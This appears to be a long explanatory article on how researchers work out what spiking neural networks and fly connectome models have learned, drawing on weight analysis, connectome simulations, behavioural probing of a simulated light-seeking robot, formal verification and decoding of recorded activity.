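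After training, inhibitory connections between neurons with opposite preferences were on average about twice as strong as those between neurons with the same preference, up from a ratio of 1.06 before training. Excitatory connections between neurons with opposite preferences were weaker, at about 0.6 times the strength of those between neurons with the same preference. Each group of neurons thus supports its own activity and suppresses the other group, an arrangement called push-pull. Networks trained only to keep a certain firing rate did not develop it, so it seems to be related to the task.

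Individual weights do not reveal this arrangement. The inhibitory weights onto excitatory neurons averaged about −1 millivolt, with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts, while the averages for neurons with the same preference and neurons with opposite preferences differed by less than half a millivolt. A statistical method might find the two groups from the weights alone, but identifying which kind of motion each group prefers would require tracing the groups back to inputs whose meaning is known.

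Networks can also learn the task without push-pull wiring. When the researchers trained other networks in which a neuron could excite some of its targets and inhibit others, the pattern did not appear, though these networks did somewhat worse. The pattern also does not reveal that the original networks relied on precise spike timing. Shifting each spike by up to 5 milliseconds raised those networks' error from 0.28 to 0.4.

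### Networks built from a formula

If someone calculated the weights instead of training them, a reader who knows the formula can sometimes recover exactly what the network is for. The best-known method for spiking networks is the Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson introduced in 2003. In the simplest case, a group of neurons represents a single number x, such as the position of an eye. Some neurons fire more as x rises and others as it falls. The designer finds a factor d_j for each neuron so that multiplying every neuron's recent firing by its factor and adding up the results gives a good estimate of x. To make the network remember x, the designer feeds the estimate back through the weights

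w_ij = α_i e_i d_j

where w_ij is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, e_i is +1 or −1 depending on which direction of change neuron i prefers, and α_i is how sensitive it is to x.

To make the memory fade with a time constant T, the designer multiplies all the weights by 1 − τ/T, where τ is the time constant of the synapses. If τ is 0.1 seconds and T is 1 second, the factor is 0.9. A reader who knows α, e and d can divide the actual weights by the ones the formula gives. A result of 1 means the network is designed to hold x indefinitely, and 0.9 means it forgets most of x within a second. Without α, e and d, the weights of 100 such neurons are a table of 10,000 values, and making them all 10% smaller wouldn't look important. Even with the formula, the reader can't tell that x is the position of an eye unless they know what the network is connected to.

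The small networks that Muhammad and colleagues built using rules are less fully understood, but their weights also have a visible structure. The weight table contains blocks of entries that are all positive or all negative, and a few key entries that must be as large or as small as possible. An evolutionary algorithm that started from random weights took 500 generations to produce a network that recognised a pattern of six letters perfectly, while networks built with the rules needed few generations or none.

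### Predicting function from a connectome

Nobody has a design formula for an animal's brain, but a connectome combined with earlier experiments can sometimes substitute for one. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review cases in which researchers used fruit fly neurons' connections to predict what the neurons do, and later experiments confirmed the predictions.

One case involves two types of visual neuron in flies, LC10a and LC10c, which carry information about fly-sized objects. A neuron called TuTuA1 receives input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, while TuTuA2 receives input from LC10c and inhibits LC10a. This wiring looks like a switch that lets one signal through at a time. In the connectome, the switch is also linked to neurons involved in aggression, so the researchers predicted that a fly's aggressive state would affect it. Experiments showed that aggressive behaviour depends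 on the switch.

Another case is the Dm3 neurons in the fly's visual system. Researchers used the connectome to divide them into three subtypes, whose fibres run along different axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. The connections between these subtypes and three other types of neuron led them to predict a circuit for detecting shapes and edges. Recordings from living flies later supported the prediction.

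In these cases, researchers drew correct conclusions from connections without running the network. But a review of successes doesn't show how often such predictions fail, and the first case relied on earlier knowledge of what the LC10 neurons respond to. Kyllmann and Keesey also caution that the number of synapses between two neurons does not directly give the strength of their connection.

### Running a fly's wiring

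Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested how much function follows from wiring by turning a fly's nervous system into a spiking network and running it without training. The connectome comes from one adult female and covers both the brain and the nerve cord, which is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The network has 172,433 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 11.75 million connections, whose weights are

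w = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits its targets. The researchers took all the parameters unchanged from an earlier model of the fly brain. Its makers had adjusted only one of them, the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis.

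The wiring reflects evolution and development, along with anything this fly learned during its life, so the simulation mainly tests whether wiring reveals function rather than learning.

#### What the synapse counts predicted

The researchers wrote down what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose roles are known from experiments on real flies. They ran the same tests on a randomly rewired network in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, as well as the signs and synapse counts of its outgoing connections. Seven pathways met the criteria and stopped working after rewiring. In one of these, neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump.

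The tests suggested that a pathway's share of a neuron's input synapses predicts whether it can make the neuron fire. Pathways that supplied at least about 2% of the synapses could, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less could not. Anyone can calculate this share from the wiring diagram without a simulation, so using it is a form of direct weight reading. But the researchers needed the simulation to find the 2% boundary, and it applies to this model's synaptic strength and threshold.

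The rule is also only approximate. One pathway that supplied 2.2% of the giant fibre's input had no effect when its neurons received 40 spikes per second and worked only at 80 or more. The giant fibre failed to activate the jump motor neuron because it supplies only 13 synapses, or 0.5% of that neuron's input. In real flies, an electrical synapse also joins the two cells, but the connectome doesn't record it. When the researchers added a connection by hand on each side, the motor neuron started to follow the giant fibre once that connection was equivalent to 104 synapses, which raised the giant fibre's share of the input to 7.9%.

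Synapse counts also gave a rough idea of how whole regions affect one another. Minnick and colleagues divided the nervous system into 24 regions, stimulated each in turn, and measured the response in the others. The number of excitatory synapses between two regions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured influence, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of regions identically. The correlation was 0.56 when they counted all synapses, whether excitatory or inhibitory. Some regions strongly influenced others without direct synapses between them, because the signal passed through a third region.

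The wiring was better at predicting when neurons would fire than whether they would. After a brief odour, neurons fewer steps from the smell receptors tended to fire earlier. But only 4% of the neurons that a signal could have reached through the wiring fired, because most signals died out before reaching the firing threshold.

#### What appeared only in the simulation

The researchers expected from the wiring that bitter taste would not suppress the response to sugar, because the shortest paths from bitter-sensing neurons to the feeding neuron are mostly excitatory. But in the simulation, bitter taste reduced the feeding neuron's response from 1.9 spikes per second to 0.02. Bitter taste also suppresses the response to sugar in real flies.

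Stimulating a steering neuron called DNa02 had opposite effects depending on background activity. In an otherwise silent network, it increased the activity of leg neurons on DNa02's own side, which would turn the simulated fly away from that side. When every neuron had a random background of about 2 spikes per second, it reduced the activity of those leg neurons instead. That would turn the fly towards the stimulated side, as in real flies, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set. In a silent network, DNa02's inhibitory influence has no firing to reduce.

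The largest error was in the sense of smell. The mushroom body, which stores memories of odours, contains neurons called Kenyon cells. In real flies, 5 to 10% of them respond to any one odour. In the simulation, 68% did, and different odours activated nearly the same cells. The cause was a loop at an earlier stage of smell processing, in which cells excite one another. When Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of 105 excitatory cells in this loop to 15% of its original strength, about 6% of the Kenyon cells responded. In real flies, these excitatory cells act on their targets through both electrical and chemical synapses. The model leaves out the electrical synapses and may make the chemical ones too strong.

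Nothing in the synapse counts indicated that these connections needed a factor of 0.15. The researchers chose it to bring the share of active Kenyon cells close to that in real flies, so this version of the network depends on recordings. The connectome has other errors. Software had wrongly classified a pair of large inhibitory cells as excitatory, and correcting this alone lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%. The connectome also contains only about a fifth as many outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell as an earlier one.

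Minnick and colleagues found that silencing several types of cells in the excitatory loop together reduced the number of Kenyon cells that responded by more than the sum of their separate effects predicted. They first silenced each of the 11 types separately. When they then silenced the three types with the most output synapses together, 25% of the Kenyon cells still responded, compared with the predicted 46%. When they silenced all 11 types, 3% still responded, compared with the predicted 40%.

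#### From wiring to behaviour

The researchers then connected the network to a simulated body and let it walk through nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources. Flies with the original wiring reached 95% of the sources, flies with rewired networks reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7%. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) also finds that exact wiring matters in fly larvae. The number and strength of connections determine the overall size of the response, but the exact wiring determines where inputs go.

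However, a hand-written rule, rather than the network, steered the fly towards odours. The rule compared the smell on the left and right and multiplied the difference by an approach score, which the network supplied. The score is the activity of mushroom body output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. It was 1.41 with the original wiring and 0.11 after rewiring. When the researchers fixed it at 1.44 in a rewired fly, the fly reached 2.55 of 3 sources in a smaller arena, compared with 0.10 before. So the wiring mostly determined whether the fly approached odours.

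A fixed rule for connecting the network to the body is still a stricter test than a trained connection, because a trained connection has made a fly's body walk even with a worm's connectome. The behaviour also depended on what the fly sensed as it moved. When the researchers ignored the network's output and replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a starting direction rotated by 30 degrees, the replayed flies reached 2% of the sources. Flies that could respond to their surroundings reached 94% from the same start.

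#### Learning at known synapses

The experiment most relevant to learned behaviour changed the synapses between Kenyon cells and mushroom body output neurons. In real flies, these synapses weaken when an odour comes with punishment. The researchers let 8,377 of these connections weaken while the simulated fly received a punishment signal, then tested whether it still approached the odour. They ran the experiment on both the network as read from the connectome and the version with the excitatory cells scaled to 0.15.

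| Network and training | Average weight afterwards (millivolts) | Approach score | Flies that reached the odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As read, no learning | 0.513 | 1.41 | 20 of 20 |
| As read, odour with punishment | 0.138 | −0.33 | 0 of 20 |
| As read, punishment without odour | 0.183 | −0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| Scaled, odour with punishment | 0.195 | −0.53 | 0 of 20 |
| Scaled, punishment without odour | 0.508 | 1.38 | 20 of 20 |

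In the scaled network, the weights clearly reveal the learned change. Someone who knows which connections can change, their normal strength, and which output neurons promote approach could predict from the weakened synapses that the fly will avoid the odour. That knowledge comes from many experiments on real flies. Minnick and colleagues also used those experiments to decide where to put the learning rule.

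In the network as read, the average weight doesn't show whether the fly learned to associate the odour with punishment. Most of the network's Kenyon cells fire even without an odour, so punishment weakens their synapses whether or not an odour is present. The scaled network avoids this problem because few of its Kenyon cells fire without an odour.

The behaviour also depended on how the body used the network's output. In another version, the approach score was the total activity of the output neurons, and all 15,523 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons could weaken. Training lowered the average weight of these connections from 0.500 to 0.128 millivolts, but 19 of 20 flies still reached the odour. The total could never become negative, and some output neurons kept firing because they received much of their input from elsewhere. A reader who saw only the weakened synapses could easily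 have predicted that the flies would avoid the odour.

### Filling in what the wiring leaves out

Another way to fill in the information missing from a connectome is to infer it from the task the circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for neurons that help a fly see motion. Many of these neurons don't spike, so their model uses continuous voltages. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type have the same properties, which leaves only 734 unknown numbers, such as time constants and the strength of a single synapse between two types.

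The researchers trained these numbers until the model could detect motion in films, without using any recordings from flies. They repeated this 50 times from the same connectome and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether cells respond more to brightening or dimming for all 32 cell types where this was known. They also identified the cells that detect motion in a particular direction.

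Models with the same wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well. They were poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell responds to most strongly, probably because detecting motion requires comparing current input with input from a moment earlier, which depends on how quickly neurons and synapses respond. Local wiring was also an unreliable guide to motion detection. Nineteen cell types had the asymmetric input that a motion detector needs, but the trained models predicted that only 12 of them respond to a particular direction.

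Knowing a network's wiring and task may not be enough to determine its activity. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examine this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks that have the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. A "teacher" network represents the real brain, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's activity.

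Feedback can turn a small uncertainty about a neuron into a large one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is g times its total input, and it excites itself with a weight of 0.5. For an outside input of 1, its rate settles at

r = g / (1 − 0.5g)

This gives a rate of 2 if g is 1 and a rate of 8 if g is 1.6. A reader who knows the weight but not g can't tell which rate is right. A single recording of the neuron's response would show which one is.

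According to a summary of a seminar on the theory (World Wide, 2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons in a large network can be enough to make the student's activity agree with the teacher's. The theory can also help researchers choose which neurons to record to learn the most about the rest.

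## What can behavioural probing show, and what does it miss?

Behavioural probing means presenting chosen inputs to a network and inferring from its outputs what it has learned. It works even when nobody can interpret the network's weights or see them. The hard part is choosing the inputs. Turner and colleagues' timing networks all answered correctly for the intervals they were trained on and differed only on longer ones, so a tester who used only the training intervals would have concluded that they had all learned the same thing.

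### A robot that drives to the light

Light-seeking robots have a long history. Chen, Hwu and colleagues (2020), in *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*, begin theirs with machines such as Gray Walter's "tortoises" of the 1940s, which steered towards lamps using a simple analog circuit. Suppose a simulated robot with a spiking network has learned to do something similar. Its arena is 4 metres square, with four lamps, each a metre from the two nearest walls. During training, the robot always started at the middle of the south wall, facing north, and only the north-east lamp was on. The robot now reaches that lamp every time. It could have learned any of these rules:

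- **Brightness:** drive towards the brightest thing in view.
- **Position:** drive to the north-east lamp, using the walls to find it.
- **Route:** drive 3 metres forward, turn right and drive 1 metre, whatever the sensors detect.

These hypotheses all predict success in the training layout, so the tester needs layouts for which they predict different results. In some of the trials below, the robot starts at the middle of the west wall, facing east, so the fixed route takes it to the south-east lamp.

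| Trial | Brightness predicts | Position predicts | Route predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | North-east | North-east | North-east |
| North-west lamp on instead | North-west | North-east | North-east |
| Start at west wall | North-east | North-east | South-east |
| Start at west wall, north-west lamp on instead | North-west | North-east | South-east |
| Start at west wall, all lamps off | No particular place | North-east | South-east |

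Changing only the lamp can rule out brightness, but it can't distinguish position from route. Changing both the lamp and the starting point distinguishes all three. A robot that ended up at a random lamp each time would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the lamp a given hypothesis predicts in ten trials in a row.

The trial in the dark can reveal a rule that isn't on the list. For example, a robot might follow a light when it sees one and otherwise go to the usual place. It would fit the brightness rule in the first four trials and the position rule in the last. Even a robot that passes every brightness trial might be responding to the lamp's colour or apparent size, and the tester would need further trials to find out.

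### Giving every trial the same start

Before testing, the researcher should save the complete network state, including spikes still travelling along delayed connections, as well as the robot's position and the state of the random number generator. Each trial then starts from a copy. Otherwise, activity left over from one trial could affect the next and make the results depend on trial order. Running the same trial twice from the same copy should produce exactly the same spikes.

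A network can carry information between tests in unexpected ways. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, found an example in a network that recognises spoken commands. The software processed recordings in batches of up to 256, and reversing their order within each batch changed the network's answer for 531 of 9,981 recordings. One step in the code mixed values from different recordings, so one recording could affect the membrane potentials calculated for another. When Dikmen kept the recordings separate at that step, their order no longer mattered. Reversing the order had only lowered overall accuracy from 86.3% to 85.9%, so the problem was hardly visible from accuracy alone.

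The researcher should run each trial on two copies of the network, one with plasticity off and one with it on. With plasticity off, the network can't learn from the test, so its behaviour reflects what it learned earlier. But freezing the weights can disrupt the behaviour, as it did in Di Paolo's robot. Comparing the two copies helps to reveal this. The researcher can also put a plastic copy through several trials in a row, without restoring it between them, to find out whether the network learns during testing.

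Repeating the trials with new random seeds for the input noise shows how reliably this particular network behaves. Training more networks from different seeds shows whether the training procedure usually leads to the same behaviour. Dikmen compared two smaller speech networks that differed only in their training seed. They recognised 72.3% and 72.5% of the recordings, but small changes in spike timing altered one network's answers about five times as often as the other's. Four recordings accounted for most of the difference.

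Finally, the researcher needs controls. Testing an untrained network in the same body shows how often the robot reaches the lamp without learning, perhaps because its wheels pull to the right. Testing a rewired network, with the same weights on different connections, shows whether the specific wiring matters. If the robot still finds the lamp after rewiring, its body or some hand-written part of the controller may explain most of its success.

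### Does the network use the timing of spikes?

A network that recognises spoken words might use the exact timing of spikes or only their number. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) designed inputs to distinguish these possibilities.

They began with an artificial task in which ten input neurons fired pairs of spikes, and the network had to tell two classes apart by the interval within each pair. The classes also differed somewhat in spike count, so counting spikes alone would give about 75% accuracy. A spiking network reached about 95%. As the researchers moved more of the spikes to random times, its accuracy fell towards 75%.

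Yu and colleagues then used two collections of speech recordings converted to spikes, one with 20 classes of spoken digits and the other with 35 classes of commands. Spike counts differ between words, so a network given only the counts can recognise many of the words. To prevent this, they kept only the input channels that were active in every recording they retained, and randomly deleted spikes until each channel had the same number of spikes in all of those recordings. A conventional network trained on the resulting counts performed at chance.

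| Accuracy with equal spike counts | Counts only | Spiking network, no delays | Spiking network, learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 5% (chance) | 23.32% | 47.86% |
| Spoken commands | 2.8% (chance) | 14.69% | 32.60% |

The spiking networks must have used timing, because the recordings contained no other information about the words. Their accuracy more than doubled when they learned delays. These figures probably understate how much timing can contribute, since randomly deleting spikes also destroys some of the timing information.

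After training, the researchers disturbed the spoken digits in several ways to find out which aspects of timing mattered. They did this with both the original recordings and those with equal counts.

Yu and colleagues shifted spikes in two ways, both times by random amounts with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds. They first shifted every spike independently, which changes both the intervals between a neuron's spikes and their timing relative to other neurons. Accuracy stayed more than 10% above that of the counts-only model. They then shifted all of a neuron's spikes by the same amount, which preserves the intervals within each neuron, and accuracy fell to the level of the counts-only model. The intervals within single neurons were therefore not enough to beat that model, and the networks relied mainly on when different neurons fired relative to one another.

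However, shared jitter shifts a neuron's average spike time more than independent jitter does. If a neuron fires four spikes and each shifts independently with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, their average time shifts with a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 25 if they all shift together. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from this averaging.

Deleting spikes at random changes both their number and their timing, so it can't show which of the two a network uses, but it does show how well the network performs when information is missing. With enough spikes deleted, accuracy on the original recordings fell below that of the counts-only model with all spikes present, and accuracy on the recordings with equal counts approached chance.

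Playing the spikes backwards preserves the counts, the intervals and which neurons fire together, but reverses the order of events. On the original recordings, both kinds of spiking network then did worse than the counts-only model, and the network with delays lost more accuracy. Accuracy rose again when the researchers moved some of the reversed spikes to random times, so the reversed timing had been misleading the networks. On the recordings with equal counts, the networks still scored above chance on reversed spikes, so they must also have used features that don't depend on the direction of time.

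Yu and colleagues point out that people also find reversed speech unintelligible, and suggest that networks with delays may be closer to biology. The shared difficulty is weak evidence for this, because any system that depends on the order of sounds should have trouble with reversed speech. The tests are much better at showing which features of the input a network needs than how it processes them.

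### What 300 successes leave open

Suppose the robot passes 300 independent trials in a row. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a robot with a failure rate of 0.5% would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so showing that the robot fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

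This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the north-east lamp was on in all 300 trials, they don't measure how often the robot would fail with a different lamp. Di Paolo's robot approached 30 lights in a row, but a tester who never played the sound would not have found out that the sound could make the robot avoid lights. The trials also have to be independent, because 300 runs from the same saved state with the same random numbers count as one trial.

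Dikmen's study shows that a good average accuracy can obscure rare failures. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tested the main network, which has 3.3 million parameters, on every input made by moving one spike to the neighbouring 5-millisecond time step within its channel, 725,070 inputs in all. The network classified 84 of the original recordings correctly. Its average accuracy on the altered versions, with each recording weighted equally, was slightly higher, at 84.54%, because the changes corrected more errors than they caused. However, the network misclassified at least one altered version for 13 of the 84 recordings, and five recordings accounted for 93% of these new errors.

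The network failed on only one of the 6,941 altered versions of one recording. A tester who tried 300 of them at random would have had a 4.3% chance of finding the failure, and would have needed about 6,600 for a 95% chance. Testing 100 random versions of each of the 84 recordings would find, on average, 7.6 of the 13 vulnerable recordings. Concentrating the same number of tests on the quarter of recordings for which the network was least confident would raise this to 9.4, but would miss the recording with a single failure, because the network was fairly confident about it. Searches guided by the network's gradients, which estimate how each small change would affect the output, found seven or eight of the 13.

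Activity inside the network also changed in many cases where it still answered correctly. Of the altered inputs that left the answer the same, 88% changed the activity in the network's final block of neurons, which behavioural probing alone would not have detected.

### Proving that no input fails

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a defined set. The tester states a property, such as "this neuron never fires between times 10 and 20", and software tries to prove it or find a counterexample.

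*Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata* (De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa, 2018) represents each neuron as a timed automaton, a machine with a few modes and a clock. The automaton collects input for a set period and then updates its potential, using a step-by-step version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. When the potential reaches the threshold, the automaton sends a spike to the automata it connects to, then ignores all input for a short time. A program called a model checker explores the possible sequences of events and checks whether any of them violates a given property.

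The researchers' worked examples have four neurons. In one, all the neurons inhibit one another, and the researchers found weights that make the first neuron always silence the others by time 70. In another, they used the model checker's counterexamples to correct the weights. After three rounds, the network fired every 20 time units, as required.

This approach soon runs into difficulty because the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, measured this for neurons that fire at random, with a probability that depends on their potential. Their most detailed model had 18 reachable states for one neuron, 246 for a chain of two, 13,180 for three and 362,289 for four. They estimate the largest networks that a model checker can handle with 2 gigabytes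 of memory:

| Model | Neurons in a chain | Neurons in a diamond-shaped network |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with rest periods after spikes | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
| Detailed, with rounded weights | 8 | 5–6 |
| Without randomness or rest periods | More than 10 | More than 10 |

The rounded weights are whole numbers from −3 to 3. Rounding makes the calculation much smaller but can change what a neuron does near its threshold. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 80 fires after one spike through a synapse of weight 80. In the rounded model, the weight becomes 2 and the threshold 3, so the same spike does not make the neuron fire. So a proof about the rounded network may not hold for the original.

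Another approach is to describe the network with equations and inequalities, then use a constraint solver to search for an input that satisfies them all and makes the network give the wrong answer. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the network is safe for the whole set of inputs. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* used the solver Z3 in this way. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) reports that the method was very slow even for small networks.

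Seong and colleagues made the problem easier by using networks in which each input neuron fires exactly once, earlier for a brighter pixel. They limit the total number of time steps by which the input spikes can shift, then check whether any allowed shift changes the network's answer. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and a limit of four steps, there are at most about 2.5 × 10^11 possible inputs. If an input neuron could instead fire at any of 100 time steps, and up to four spikes could appear or disappear, there would be about 1.6 × 10^18. They report that their method can verify networks that were previously too large to verify.

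Verification can find problems that an accuracy score misses. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted conventional networks that control machines into spiking ones and checked whether their outputs could ever leave a safe range. They first tested random inputs, which takes little computation, and used a solver only if they found no violation. With three time steps per decision, a network controlling a double pendulum had errors of 0.36 and 0.07 on its two outputs, within the target of 0.4, but it could still produce unsafe outputs. With four steps, it was safe for every allowed input. The neurons in these networks can send spikes of different sizes, which makes them less typical of spiking networks.

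A controller's safety can also depend on the machine around it. *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* describes spiking controllers, including one that makes a car follow another, as networks of timed automata. It reports attempts to verify them with both model checking and statistical verification, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) expect formal verification to suit medium-sized models and testing to remain the option for large ones.

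Dikmen's experiment was also exhaustive, and on a much larger network, but it only covered moving one spike by one time step in 100 recordings. Allowing two such changes at once would increase the average number of altered versions per recording from about 7,250 to about 26 million. Even a complete proof covers only the property somebody chose to check. A proof that small timing changes never affect where the robot goes would not show whether the robot was following the light or a fixed route.

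### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Probing can show what a whole system does without showing which part is responsible. One example is a worm network that makes a simulated fly walk. Work on it had already begun when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced in 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Eon released a video of its brain model controlling a simulated fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that the company used deep reinforcement learning to combine a fly connectome with existing models of the fly's body and part of its visual system.

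Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*. They replaced the fly's brain with a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They kept the worm network's parameters fixed and trained a second network to connect it to the fly's body. This interface converted signals from the body into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Reinforcement learning adjusted the interface until the body reproduced the movements of a walking fly.

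The simulated fly walked realistically. A tester who looked only at its walking and knew that the controller included a connectome might have concluded that the connectome contained a fly's walking circuit. The behaviour was good evidence that the combined system could walk, but not that the brain model worked like a fly's brain.

Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have done the job just as well, because all the learning took place in the interface. A fixed network can turn its inputs into many patterns of activity, and training can find a combination of those patterns that moves the legs correctly. Two outside scientists made similar points to The Transmitter. Benjamin Cowley said that even 300 neurons provide enough varied activity for this, and Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might make the fly body walk if researchers connected it in the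 same way.

Brunton and colleagues did not test a random network. A reviewer for *eLife*, which published the preprint with three public reviews, asked them to replace the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome or some other simple dynamical system. The reviewer also wanted a precise description of the walking task, because imitating a short stretch of movement might not require much computation. The published version does not include changes made in response to the reviews.

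The other reviewers questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the interface may have used a real worm rhythm to time the fly's steps. If so, the worm's wiring contributed something, though not a fly's walking mechanism. One reviewer suspected that the trick would be harder with behaviours such as navigating by sight. These objections limit what the experiment shows about connectomes, but it still gives reason for caution when judging a mechanism by behaviour.

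Philip Shiu of Eon agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon had not published the details of its method, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its fly connectome did better than a random network.

One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was wrong if they hadn't known from the start. Rewiring the connectome, as Minnick and colleagues did with theirs, would help. If a rewired worm network made the fly walk just as well after training, the worm's specific wiring would be unnecessary. If the fly walked worse, the wiring would matter to the model, but the researchers would still need evidence from real flies to show that they walk the same way.

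## What can recorded activity show, and how can it mislead?

A recording of a network's activity can show what information the network contains, where it is and when it appears, even if nobody can interpret the weights. In Di Paolo's robot, for example, the weights revealed little about whether the robot was approaching or avoiding lights, but the rapid firing of its neurons made the difference obvious. A recording doesn't show by itself, however, that the network uses the information.

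Most recordings are harder to interpret than that one. A network of 1,000 neurons that each fire ten times a second produces 600,000 spikes a minute, and a list of them is no easier to read than a table of weights. Researchers therefore use activity readouts, which are analyses of recorded spikes or membrane potentials that estimate what a network represents or is about to do.

| Method | What it estimates |
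|---|---|
| Spike-triggered average | Which input tends to come before a neuron's spike |
| Decoder | What information the activity contains |
| Population trajectory | How the joint activity of many neurons changes over time |
| Attribution map | Which parts of an input drove the output |
| Feature visualisation | Which input excites a unit most |
| Transfer entropy | Whose past activity helps to predict whose spikes |

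### What comes before a spike

The spike-triggered average is the average input that preceded a neuron's spikes. If the neuron fired n times, at times t₁ to tₙ, and s(t) is the input at time t, the average input τ milliseconds before a spike is

STA(τ) = (1/n) Σ s(t_k − τ)

Suppose two lamps switch on and off at random, and each lamp is recorded as +1 when on and −1 when off. If a neuron fires only when both lamps are on, the average value of each lamp when the neuron fires is +1. If the neuron fires when at least one lamp is on, the average is +1/3 for each, because each lamp is on in two of the three combinations that make the neuron fire.

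If two lamps are each recorded as +1 when on and −1 when off, a neuron that fires when exactly one is on has an average of 0 for each lamp before its spikes, the same as a neuron that ignores the lamps. A researcher can tell the two neurons apart by averaging the product of the lamps' values, which is always −1 before a spike of the first neuron and averages 0 for the second. But the researcher has to think of checking pairs of inputs, and a 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs.

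The inputs also have to vary independently. If lamps A and B always came on together, their averages would be identical even if the neuron responded only to A.

### Fitting a decoder

A decoder is a separate model that a researcher trains to predict a stimulus, variable or action from recorded activity. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the middle layer of a robot's network contains information about which of two lamps is on. They record 50 neurons for 200 milliseconds in each of 200 trials, with each lamp on in half of the trials.

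They first divide each trial into time bins. Ten bins of 20 milliseconds turn a trial into 500 spike counts, one for each neuron in each bin. Wider bins lose information about timing, while narrower ones give the decoder more numbers to fit. A simple linear decoder multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results, and picks a lamp according to whether the total is above a threshold.

The researcher fits these weights on 160 trials and tests the decoder on the other 40. Separate test trials are essential because a decoder with 500 weights can usually fit 160 trials perfectly even if the spikes are unrelated to the lamps. Bins from the same trial must not be split between fitting and testing, or the decoder could succeed by recognising the trial.

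Even with held-out trials, a decoder performing at chance will get at least 26 of 40 right about 4% of the time. As a control, the researcher shuffles the lamp labels among the trials, refits and retests the decoder, and repeats this many times. The real accuracy should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling single trials isn't enough if one lamp was on throughout the first half of the session, because the decoder could then use any slow drift in the network's activity to tell early trials from late ones. Mixing trials of the two lamps throughout the session avoids this.

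The last step is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same structure. Random connections often mix the input without destroying the information in it, so a decoder may do well there too, in which case the trained network's result is weak evidence of learning. Decoding the input directly is another useful comparison. A linear classifier can recognise about 92% of MNIST digits from the pixels alone, more than the 87.0% that Diehl and Cook's 400-neuron network achieves. Decoding the digits from the network's input spikes would therefore show nothing about what the network had learned.

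Researchers usually start with a linear decoder because a more complicated one might do the difficult part of the task itself. When a linear decoder succeeds, a single downstream neuron could probably extract the information too. In conventional networks, researchers apply these decoders, called linear probes, to successive layers to find where the classes become easy to separate.

### Five spikes from each neuron

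A decoder can find information only in the features it receives. Suppose two neurons each fire five spikes in every one-second trial. They always fire together under stimulus A, but under stimulus B the second neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the first. The first neuron's spikes are at least 20 milliseconds apart, and their times vary randomly from trial to trial.

| Stimulus | Spikes from neuron 1 | Spikes from neuron 2 | Pairs of spikes within 2 ms |
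|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A decoder that uses spike counts receives 5 and 5 in every trial, so it always gives the same answer. If the stimuli are equally common, it is right half the time, however many trials it trains on. A decoder that counts pairs of spikes within 2 milliseconds of each other gets 5 for stimulus A and 0 for stimulus B, so it is always right.

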